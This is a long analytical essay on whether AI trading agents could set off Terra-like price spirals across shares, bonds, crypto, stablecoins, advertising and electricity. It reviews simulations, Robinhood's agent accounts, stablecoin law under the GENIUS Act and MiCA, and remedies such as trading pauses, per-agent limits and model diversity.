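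*Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (Li, 2026) describes the experiment nearest to Terra's situation. In it, 15 AI borrowers used a token as collateral for loans and spent the loans on more of the same token. The market valued their collateral at its own trading price for the token, so each purchase raised the price and let everyone borrow a little more. If all 15 had bought five tokens each at once, the price would have risen from $100 to about $117. A borrower with ten tokens and a limit of 70% of their value could then have owed $818 instead of $700, with no new money behind the token. Terra's self-reinforcing loop worked similarly while LUNA was rising.

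Li mainly studied the effect of the order in which the agents saw their three options. Every agent saw "borrow and buy" first in some markets and "sell and repay" first in others. The markets with borrowing first ended up with 58% more debt, even though the order contained no information, and the difference was extremely unlikely to be due to chance. The agents came from three model families, but one of them, Llama, made 86% of the purchases on credit, and another, Qwen, never traded. One model can therefore make most of the important decisions even in a market that includes several.

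No spiral followed. After each round, an arbitrageur moved the price a quarter of the way back towards an outside reference price of $100, and no borrower's debt grew large enough to trigger a forced sale. Li then calculated that if the token's price had dropped, unpaid debts on the final loans would have been about four times as large in the markets that listed borrowing first. This shows how agents could build up a fragile position together, but the agents never had to trade through such a drop.

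Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which AI agents trade a token whose backing depends on its own price, as UST's did. Two recent stablecoin studies cover a similar subject with different methods. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (You, Kuehlkamp and Joshi, 2026) simulates crises in a coin with outside collateral. Its main results come from simple scripted traders, and it uses language models only in a small demonstration. *Who Restores the Peg?* (2026) models traders and arbitrageurs with equations rather than AI agents.

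Wang and Saxena's market gives a rough idea of what such an experiment might find. Suppose the fundamental value, which is fixed at $100 in their market, instead falls by s dollars for each dollar the price falls. If s is 0.5 and the price falls from $100 to $90, the fundamental value falls to $95. Value traders then see a gap of $5 instead of $10, so they buy half as much. In general, they buy 80 × (1 − s) shares a second for each dollar the price has fallen.

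Setting s to 0.5 is mathematically the same as removing half the value traders, which Wang and Saxena tested. In that test, the ten-minute sale lowered the price by 5.1% without agents and by 18.0% with 400 DeepSeek agents, compared with 2.6% and about 6.6% in the original market. The agents therefore added almost 13 percentage points to the fall, up from 4. At s = 1, the share would lose a dollar of value for each dollar its price fell, so the value traders would never see a bargain. They would not buy, and nothing would push the price back up when the selling stopped.

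## How exposed are today's markets?

In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a few hundred AI agents trading the same share could deepen a crash. By September 2026, customers of one American broker had opened more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents to trade in. Most of those accounts are small, and their owners can choose among thousands of shares, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. A market's exposure depends on how much its AI agents can trade compared with everyone else in it.

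### Small investors' agents

The broker is Robinhood, which is popular with small investors. In May 2026 it began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account. The Information, a technology news site, reported more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. Robinhood (2026) gave the figure of 150,000 on 29 September, when it announced agents built into its own app. The number had roughly doubled in under three months, and about one customer in 200 had such an account.

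Robinhood also stated that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, which works out at 200 uses per account. Most of these are probably not trades, because using a tool can mean just looking up a price, although *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes them all as "transacting". In July many customers were still experimenting, for instance by comparing an agent's results with their own, and some used the accounts mainly for research.

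Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors in October that customers had put over $250 million into agentic accounts. This figure should be treated as approximate because it comes from 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call that garbles some other numbers. The $250 million is roughly $1,700 per account and 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers keep at Robinhood.

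Robinhood hasn't published the agents' share of trading, but these figures allow a rough estimate. Robinhood reported about $320 billion of stock trading in October 2025. The table is based on the assumptions that this was a typical month and that agents have all their money in stocks. Each time they replace all their holdings, they sell $250 million of stock and buy another $250 million.

| How often agents replace all their shares | Their trading per month | Part of Robinhood's share trading |
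|---|---|---|
| Once a month | $0.5bn | 0.2% |
| Once a week | $2.2bn | 0.7% |
| Every trading day | $10.5bn | 3.3% |

Even in the last row, the agents would account for less than 0.1% of trading in the American share market, where well over $500 billion of shares change hands on an ordinary day. The estimate could be too low, because Robinhood also lets agents trade options, which can give a small account exposure to a much larger amount of shares. But it would have to be too low by a very large factor for the agents' trading to matter for Apple or Microsoft.

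A small company's shares are more exposed. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, selling $12 million of a thinly traded share over ten minutes lowered its price by 2.6%. About 7,000 agentic accounts of average size, or one in 20 of those open in September, together hold $12 million.

Shared models and data could plausibly lead 7,000 agents to buy the same small company's shares. Customers choose from a short list of OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-6 Luna, which is free until the end of 2026. They can also subscribe their agents to data services, such as a "Viral Stocks Detector" that tracks social media chatter about American shares. Roberts raises the possibility that agents might confer and move into or out of an asset together, though they wouldn't need to confer if enough of them were reading the same feed.

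Customers have to approve each trade in the Robinhood app by default, but they can turn this setting off. Robinhood hasn't published how many do. Its rivals eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents, so the total number of agents is higher than Robinhood's figure.

### Professional firms

Banks and trading firms move far more money than Robinhood's customers, and many of them already automate most of their trading decisions. The fullest account of how they use AI is *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets. It draws on discussions with member firms.

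In most cases AI supplies one component of a larger trading system. A learned model might forecast the price or estimate how easily the market could absorb an order, and a conventional program then uses the result to place the order. Some firms also let AI choose the exchange or split a large order into smaller ones. FMSB found no fully autonomous AI trading and does not believe that firms use generative AI, which includes language models, to trade directly. Speed is one obstacle. In one FMSB example, a language model reads news and analysts' reports for a currency dealer, who uses its output only as a background signal because the model is too slow to set the prices that clients see.

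Professional firms also enforce limits on order sizes, prices and positions outside the AI, so the model can't override them. People who build their own agents may have no such protection. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven academic trading designs and found that none enforced a position limit or a stop-loss outside the language model. None could send orders to a broker either, so anyone who trades with one of these designs has to add both the limits and the broker connection.

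In the June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Breeden gave the Bank of England's view that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. Breeden cites the FMSB review as evidence, so the speech doesn't independently confirm the review's findings.

The review is limited because its members have reasons to describe their systems as well controlled and to keep their best ideas to themselves. Barnes (2026), in *FILS US 2026*, heard much the same as the review reported from speakers preparing for a bond-trading conference, one of whom answered "not yet". But Barnes suspected that public panels showed only the more cautious part of what firms were building. The review also dates from February, which is a long time ago for this technology.

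A feedback loop can form without fully autonomous AI agents. The trading programs involved in the 2010 flash crash didn't rely on AI. If 50 firms feed similar AI forecasts into ordinary trading programs, those programs can all sell at once, even though no AI agent has placed an order.

FMSB uses a hypothetical case to show how a spiral might begin. Two large dealers let learning agents set their prices for the bonds of medium-sized companies. One agent detects a price movement and trades faster, without recognising that its own orders are causing it. The other picks up the same signal, and both may simultaneously stop offering to trade. These bonds trade much less often than large companies' shares, so there may be few other orders to correct the mistake.

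### Crypto

Nobody appears to have published a reliable measure of how much crypto trading AI agents do. A public ledger doesn't show whether a person, a simple script or a language model decided on a trade, and company totals don't either. For example, Robinhood's own blockchain handled over $100 billion of trades on decentralised exchanges (exchanges that run as smart contracts) between July and October 2026, but that total includes all three.

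The best measurements still come from Barton and colleagues, who covered one memecoin platform for three weeks. There seems to be no comparable record of AI agents using real money in lending markets, although the contracts they would borrow from already value and sell collateral automatically.

Agents can also pay for things in stablecoins. In May 2025 Coinbase introduced x402, a standard that lets programs pay for web services with them. Its use jumped that October, when people used it to buy a new memecoin called PING, so the number of payments is a poor guide to how many AI agents are buying things. An agent that keeps a few dollars of the stablecoin USDC to buy data is unlikely to start a run on it.

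The risk is clearer in how prices form. Many tokens trade in pools that work by a simple rule: the number of tokens in the pool multiplied by the number of dollars must stay the same. Suppose a pool contains $100,000 worth of a token and $100,000 in a stablecoin. If someone sells $10,000 worth of the token into it, there are 1.1 times as many tokens and 1/1.1 times as many dollars. The new price is

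1 ÷ 1.1² ≈ 0.83

times the old one, a fall of 17%. Six agents with the average Robinhood balance could do that. In a pool 1,000 times as large, the same sale would lower the price by 0.02%.

For small sales, the price falls by about twice the percentage that the sale adds to the pool's tokens. Selling $500 worth into the smaller pool therefore lowers the price by 1%. If each 1% fall leads holders to sell another $500 worth, the loop gain is 1 and the falls don't die out. In the larger pool, holders would have to sell $500,000 worth after each 1% fall to produce the same gain.

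### Stablecoins that still depend on themselves

A stablecoin can be fully collateralised and still depend on people's confidence in it, if the collateral is a token that loses value when that confidence falls. A useful test is what the collateral would be worth if nobody wanted the stablecoin any more. Dollars in a bank would keep all their value, and ether would keep nearly all of its value, since most people own it for other reasons.

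Synthetix's sUSD did badly on this test in 2025. Users created it by locking up SNX, the Synthetix trading platform's own token, which would be worth little if people lost confidence in the platform. In April, sUSD fell to around 70 cents after Synthetix changed its rules in a way that gave individual SNX owners less reason to buy the coin back when it was cheap. USDD, a coin on the Tron blockchain, was a milder case because its collateral included reserve-backed stablecoins as well as Tron's own token, TRX.

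Each of these coins was worth less than $1 billion in mid-2025, compared with 18.5 billion UST before the crash. Neither had Terra's most dangerous feature, which let holders redeem UST for newly created Luna. A fall in the price of SNX could leave sUSD with too little collateral, but it couldn't multiply the supply of SNX thousands of times.

### Shopping, advertising and electricity

In shopping, sellers have automated much more than buyers have. For years, retailers and petrol stations have used software that responds to rivals' prices without a person approving each change. According to Breeden, shoppers have mainly used AI agents for recommendations and still make the purchase themselves.

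That is starting to change. Robinhood lets an agent pay with a virtual credit card, and Fortune (2026) lists Stripe and Ramp as offering similar cards. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the example of an agent buying limited-release sneakers when they drop below a target price. An agent with that instruction supports a falling price, much as a value buyer does. An agent buying sneakers to resell would be different, because its decisions would depend on what other buyers might pay next week.

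Advertising may be the market where learned programs set the most prices today. When someone opens a web page, advertisers' software can bid for the ad space in a fraction of a second. Google's automated bidding, for example, uses a learned model to choose a separate bid for each auction. Bidders usually can't see each other's bids, but they learn whether they won and what it cost, so they respond to each other indirectly. Most have a budget, and many have a target, such as $20 of advertising per sale. If bidding raises the cost per sale to $30, a program with that target bids less, which brings the price down.

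Programs also trade in Europe's short-term electricity markets without a person approving each order, and almost every order there seems to be a response to an earlier one. It is unclear how many of these programs use AI. Each contract ends in the physical delivery of power over a set period, such as six to seven in the evening. A power station's owner knows what the fuel costs and will sell more when the price is well above that, if there is capacity to spare. When there isn't, the price can shoot up, but any loop of orders responding to one another has to end by delivery.

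### Which markets come closest to Terra?

The table compares these markets on three of the conditions that matter most for a spiral.

| Market | Can agents see each other's trades or prices? | Can their orders move the price? | What anchors value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies' shares | Yes, without names | Hardly, at today's size | Company profits |
| Small companies' shares | Yes, without names | Yes, if thousands act together | Company profits, though fewer investors follow them |
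| Company bonds | Partly | Yes, in rarely traded bonds | Promised repayments |
| Thinly traded crypto tokens | Yes, on a public ledger | Yes, with a few thousand dollars | Often nothing |
| Shopping | Sellers' prices | Yes, for sellers' programs | Production costs and usefulness |
| Advertising | Only through their own results | Yes | The sales an advert brings |
| Electricity | Yes | Yes, especially when supply is short | Fuel costs and delivery |

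Thinly traded tokens come closest to Terra's conditions. Anyone can follow the selling as it happens, small orders move the price, and value buyers have no way to calculate whether a memecoin that has lost 80% is a bargain. Large share markets are furthest from those conditions because agents are a tiny part of trading and a company's profits don't normally depend on its share price on a given day.

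A market's exposure also depends on how much damage a spiral would do. When a memecoin collapses, its owners lose their money and little else happens. UST did so much damage because people had put their savings into it, thinking it was as safe as a dollar. A thinly traded token becomes more dangerous when it serves as collateral for loans or for a stablecoin, because its fall then forces sales by people who may never have meant to speculate on it.

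### Why the loop gain may stay low

It is reasonable to think that AI agents won't cause serious trouble in any large market soon. Robinhood's customers write their own instructions, so one agent may buy when prices fall while another sells. Wang and Saxena found that models also differ in how they respond to falling prices. Professional firms cap what their programs can do, and FMSB considers the systemic risk from AI limited for now. In a deep market, these differences and limits leave plenty of other traders to absorb the agents' orders.

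This case is convincing for shares in large companies during normal hours. But it depends on the variety lasting when it's needed, and dramatic news can remove it. In 2000 a fake press release cut the market value of Emulex, an American technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. When Wang and Saxena gave that release to their three models, all three sold everything they had.

Liquidity also varies by day and hour. Robinhood plans to open weekend trading in some American shares and to offer a feature called Loops, which lets an agent follow a strategy overnight. An agent that hardly matters on a Tuesday afternoon could be a much larger part of the market at 3am on a Sunday, when most people who might buy shares that had become cheap are asleep.

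## What can stop such a spiral?

Loop gain, λ(Nb − v) in the earlier formula, depends on how much each agent sells, how many agents sell together, how far each sale moves the price and how strongly a lower price attracts buying. A remedy can change any of these four factors or slow the loop to give buyers time to arrive. The table lists the main candidate remedies and how far each had progressed by early December 2026.

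| Remedy | Effect on the loop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves from outside the system | The backing keeps its value as holders leave | Law in the EU since 2024; US law passed in 2025, with some rules still in draft |
| Redemption limits | Slower exit | Both laws give regulators powers over them |
| Price bands and trading pauses | Slower selling | In force for US shares; no common rule for crypto |
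| Limits on each agent | Less selling per agent | General rules for brokers, apparently none specific to AI agents |
| Mixing models | Fewer agents selling together | Apparently no rule |
| Studying groups of agents | None directly, but it can reveal a high loop gain | Research only |

### Reserves from outside the system

Redeeming a tenth of all UST on 7 May 2022 would have created new LUNA worth about 8% of all the LUNA in circulation. If every dollar stablecoin in late 2026 were backed only by US Treasury bills and holders redeemed a tenth of the coins, issuers would have to sell about $28 billion of bills, less than 0.5% of a market of over $6 trillion. People buy Treasury bills whether or not anyone still wants the stablecoin, so the backing doesn't lose its value as holders leave.

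The US *GENIUS Act* (2025) requires issuers of "payment stablecoins" to hold at least one dollar of such reserves for each dollar of coins. The reserve may consist of cash, bank deposits available on demand, US government debt due within 93 days, overnight loans backed by government debt, and funds that own only these. The list does not include an issuer's own token. Regulators can approve other federal government assets that are just as easy to sell.

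These rules may not cover a coin like UST. The Act covers a coin only if its issuer must redeem it for a national currency or a bank deposit in that currency, and the native swap paid UST holders in LUNA. On a plain reading, UST would not have been a payment stablecoin, so the Act's ban on unapproved issuers would not have applied to it. A House bill from earlier in 2025 would have imposed a two-year ban on new coins backed by their issuer's own token, but Congress ordered only a study.

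It told the Treasury to study stablecoins outside the main rules, including "endogenously collateralized" ones. These are coins that someone promises to redeem for a fixed amount of money and whose price "relies solely on the value of another digital asset" from the same originator. Because of the word "solely", Terraform could have argued that UST did not fit this definition, since Terra's foundation held a bitcoin reserve by 2022. The wider study should cover such a coin anyway. The Treasury's report was due by 18 July 2026 and does not appear to be public.

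The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1114* (2023), usually called MiCA, is stricter on this point. It classifies coins by what they aim to track, regardless of how they hold their price. Any coin that tracks one official currency, including an algorithmic stablecoin, must be issued by an authorised bank or electronic money institution, and holders can redeem it at face value in that currency at any time. Under these rules, UST holders would have had a right to dollars. MiCA has no separate ban on coins backed by their issuer's own token, but an issuer with no other backing could hardly meet these conditions.

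MiCA works less well when nobody is in charge of a coin. It defines issuers as entities with control over the creation of a coin, so a contract that no one controls might have no issuer for the authorities to license. Terra would have been a fairly easy case, since Terraform was a company with an address and created most of the UST. MiCA also lets EU residents buy coins from a foreign firm if they approach the firm themselves.

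MiCA also bars issuers and crypto firms from paying interest on these coins. Most UST was deposited at Anchor to earn 19.5% interest, so an effective ban would have kept UST much smaller, though it would not have weakened the loop itself. It is less certain that the ban would have applied to Anchor, which was a set of smart contracts run by votes.

MiCA's stablecoin rules have applied since June 2024, but the American rules are still being written. Gibson Dunn's *The GENIUS Act*, a law firm's summary, says the US law takes effect 18 months after enactment, or 120 days after regulators issue final rules if that is earlier, which means 18 January 2027 at the latest. Regulators had until July 2026 to write their rules, but the Treasury did not propose standards for entry to the US market until August (Law360, *Treasury Plan Would Map Boundaries Of US Stablecoin Market*). Faridi's (2026) *Blockchain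 Association Calls For Sharper Boundaries In Treasury’s GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules* reports that the Blockchain Association, an industry group, was still asking for changes on 19 October. Exchanges have until July 2028 to stop selling payment stablecoins from unapproved issuers.

Requiring safe reserves has drawbacks. When people move money from bank deposits to stablecoins, banks have less to lend, and issuers can't replace that lending because the Act bars them from putting reserves into private loans. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites an estimate that stablecoins could reduce bank lending by between $65 billion and $1.26 trillion, a range so wide that the size of the effect is largely unknown. Liang and Neiman (2026), in *Stablecoins After GENIUS*, add that issuers' demand for Treasury bills would make government borrowing cheaper but shift it towards short-term debt, making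 interest costs vary more from year to year.

Reserves don't rule out runs either. Aronoff, Calabia and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* that an issuer can pay a dollar per coin only if the markets for Treasury bills and for short-term loans against them are working. Bank deposits are another risk, and the Act still allows them in reserves. USDC lost its peg in March 2023 because part of its reserve was in a failed bank. But only that part was in doubt, and nothing holders did could make the rest of the reserve worthless.

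### Why limits on redemption can backfire

Terra's rising swap fee protected LUNA but hurt UST, and any limit on redemption has the same tradeoff. An arbitrageur who has to wait three months for a dollar, or may not get it at all, will pay less for the coin.

Stopping all withdrawals can sometimes work. In the earlier game with two depositors, a bank that refused to pay anyone until its asset matured would prevent a run, and both depositors would get $150, because the asset earns the same whether or not they are frightened. LUNA's value, by contrast, depended on people wanting UST, and few would want a coin they couldn't get out of. Even in the bank's case, a depositor who needs the money today goes without, which is a serious defect in something people use as cash.

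Expecting a stop can also cause the run it is meant to prevent. Suppose a stablecoin has full reserves, but holders see a 20% chance that redemptions will close tomorrow, and they expect a coin that is locked in to trade at 80 cents. Waiting is worth

0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $0.80 = $0.96

and redeeming today pays $1. Holders who do this sum will redeem today, although the reserves are sound.

Allowing a fund to suspend withdrawals can make investors leave sooner, as happened at American money market funds. These funds take in cash and buy short-term debt, much as stablecoin issuers do. A 2014 reform let many of them suspend withdrawals once their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In March 2020, investors left faster when a fund was closer to that threshold. The SEC abolished these suspensions in 2023 and required some funds to charge departing investors a fee on days of heavy withdrawals.

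A fee more directly reduces the incentive to redeem early. In the example, a 4-cent fee would make redeeming today no better than waiting. But, like Terra's swap fee, it would loosen the peg for as long as it applied.

Congress took most of these decisions away from issuers. Under the GENIUS Act, only a regulator can impose discretionary limits on timely redemption, and an issuer must give customers seven days' notice before changing its fees. Terra went from its first slip to the suspension of the swap in six days, so a fee announced at the first slip would have come too late. The Act leaves open whether a fee that rises automatically with volume counts as a change. In the EU, the authorities can temporarily suspend redemption of coins that track something other than a single currency. Giving regulators the decision prevents an issuer from restricting redemption for its own convenience,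 but holders may still rush to redeem if they think a regulator is about to act.

### Price bands and trading pauses

The US trading pause that Wang and Saxena tested belongs to a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down, which exchanges and regulators introduced after the 2010 flash crash. It began as a trial in 2013 and became permanent in 2019. The rule keeps trades within a band around a share's average price over five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band. The band is 5% for large companies' shares, usually 10% for smaller companies' shares, and wider still for shares at $3 or less. After a pause, trading restarts with an auction that matches as many orders as possible at one price, and the band then moves to that price.

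If a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can sell them below $95. A sale at one cent, like those in Accenture in 2010, is impossible while the rule applies. The price can still fall a long way in stages. If it reopened at the bottom of the band after every pause, it would halve after 14 pauses. That would take more than an hour, which is long enough for an investor to notice that the company is worth more than its share price.

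The rule doesn't catch a steady decline, as the simulated crash after a false report showed. A share that fell by 1% every minute would stay within 2.5 to 3.5% below its five-minute average, so it would lose 45% in an hour without triggering a pause. The bands are also widest for small companies' shares, where AI agents have the best chance of moving the price. Exchanges wrote the rule for regular trading hours, 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., so Robinhood's planned weekend trading would need its own protection.

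Pauses can do harm by stopping the people who would have corrected a price. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, the rule paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 American shares and funds. Many of the funds owned a basket of shares. When such a fund is cheaper than its basket, arbitrageurs normally buy the fund and sell the shares. With so many pauses, they couldn't tell what the basket was worth or be sure of completing both trades, so they held back, and some funds traded far below the value of their shares.

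China's own experience in January 2016 was worse. Its new circuit breaker paused all share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, prices hit the second threshold within minutes of reopening. On 7 January, the whole session lasted about half an hour, including the pause. After the pause, anyone who still wanted to sell that day had to do so before the fall reached 7%. Regulators dropped the rule after four trading days. We can't use two days to separate the rush to sell before the market closed from selling that would have happened anyway, but the pattern fits the arithmetic of the locked-in coin.

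The equivalent American thresholds are much further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%. The market reached the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020 and did not fall as far as 13% on any of them. Wide gaps therefore seem safer, though they also allow a deeper fall before the next pause. An AI agent that knows the rules might sell ahead of a threshold more consistently than people do.

A pause helps most when buyers have a reason to return, as they did in 2010. Terra's validators temporarily stopped the whole blockchain on 12 May 2022, but LUNA kept collapsing. Some crypto exchanges were still trading it, but even a longer, better coordinated halt would have left LUNA holders with no recovery to wait for.

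### Limits on each agent

Since 2011, the SEC has required US brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically before sending them on, and to block any that exceed a customer's credit or look like mistakes. These checks apply to an AI agent's orders too, and the agent can't change the result by arguing. But they don't stop a sensible-looking order to sell everything in a falling market.

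Hard caps on each agent's position and losses worked well in Wang and Saxena's simulation, but regulators have yet to require them for small investors' agents. Foster and Sherman (2026), two senior Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led a letter to the SEC on 23 June that asked, among 13 questions, whether it had required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order sizes. They noted that brokers, in their own disclosures, deny any control, supervision or monitoring of customers' agents. The letter has no legal force. In the blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, elmerdata.ai (2026) found no public reply by 13 August, two weeks after the deadline, and none appears to have come out since. FINRA, the industry's self-regulator for US brokers, has only published observations. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes agents that trade with varying levels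 of human oversight and asks firms for feedback.

A position limit reduces what one agent can sell, but the market has to absorb what all of them sell. In the earlier example, 500 agents with 20 shares each could lower the price by $4 at most. With 5,000 agents, keeping the drop to $4 would require a limit of two shares each. No broker would set such a limit to protect its customers, because they would leave for a rival. A limit on all agents' combined orders in one small company's shares would address the problem better, though someone would have to decide whose orders go first.

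Limits can also keep out buyers. An agent that already owns its maximum can't buy more when the shares become cheap, and an agent that has to stop after a 3% loss can't help the price recover. A badly chosen loss limit, such as a stop-loss order, can strengthen the loop.

### Would a mix of models help?

If everyone's agents run on one model, a natural response is to spread them over several. How much this helps depends on how differently the models behave. Suppose a large population of agents is divided equally among K models. Two agents picked at random then share a model with probability 1/K, and the average correlation between their trading errors is

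s/K + d × (1 − 1/K)

where s is the correlation between agents on the same model and d is the correlation between agents on different ones. The experiment with seven language models in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* gives a d of about 0.48. For s, the table uses an assumed value of 0.9. The last column compares the typical size of the population's average error with what it would be under one model.

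| Number of models | Average correlation | Size of average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.59 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 76% |
| No limit | 0.48 | 73% |

Using two models instead of one achieves almost half of the possible improvement, and adding more after four helps little. Even with unlimited models, nearly three-quarters of the problem would remain. Judging from that experiment, the models needn't come from different companies, but more capable ones tend to agree more. If that holds, d will rise as models improve, and diversity will help less each year unless some investors accept weaker models.

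In a spiral, how the models respond to falling prices matters more than these errors. Mixing models gives the market their average response. This helps if everyone would otherwise have used the model that sells fastest, but makes things worse if they would have used one that waits. Mixing doesn't help against a false report that all the models treat as true.

Supervisors might therefore learn more by testing agents together with their instructions, since the instructions made such a difference to the simulated Luna agents. For the same reason, diversity of instructions and data may help more than diversity of models. No financial regulator appears to have required either kind of diversity. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to assess their dependence on a single technology supplier. It mainly addresses the supplier's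 failure, rather than the danger that a model working perfectly gives many firms the same answer.

### Observing the whole population

An investment firm can test its own agent, but it can't tell from its own records how many others would sell at the same moment. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank as partners, announced a simulation to try to find out. *Project Logos* (2026) will have language-model agents manage portfolios in an artificial market. Researchers will run rule-based managers under the same conditions to compare how each type interprets information, moves money and responds to constraints over time.

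The comparison should help show how much of the danger comes from language models and how much from automation of any kind, a question the existing simulations leave open. The project's plan also includes stress conditions and ways of influencing the agents' behaviour, according to a BIS poster for *Project Logos*. There are no results yet, and because portfolio managers decide what to own over weeks or months, the findings may have little bearing on agents that trade every few minutes or on a run on a stablecoin.

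In a Bank of England speech on 30 June, Breeden described the project as a way of studying herding and raised several possible remedies as questions to explore. One is to write public aims, such as market stability, into the agents' objectives. But an agent that keeps its holdings to support stability while others sell will lose its owner's money, just as small depositors at Anchor lost money by leaving late. Owners would switch to one that put their returns first unless everyone had to follow the same rule.

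Breeden also asked whether markets need a kill switch that could limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose one, and the Bank has published no design. A switch that stopped everyone would be a circuit breaker, with the drawbacks already seen in China, while one that stopped only AI agents would have to recognise their orders. EU trading records identify the algorithm behind an order, but not which language model, if any, it relies on.

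Stopping some agents could even make matters worse. In the earlier example with 500 agents, 300 sold when the price fell and 200 bought, which gave a loop gain of 0.2. If the 200 buyers all used one company's model and the authorities switched off that model by mistake, the loop gain would rise to 0.6. The authorities would need to know before a crisis how each model behaves in a falling market, because they would have no time to find out during one.

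International work is at an earlier stage. On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. The Board's recommendations aren't binding until national authorities adopt them. A week later, G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss further AI's opportunities and risks, including in finance.
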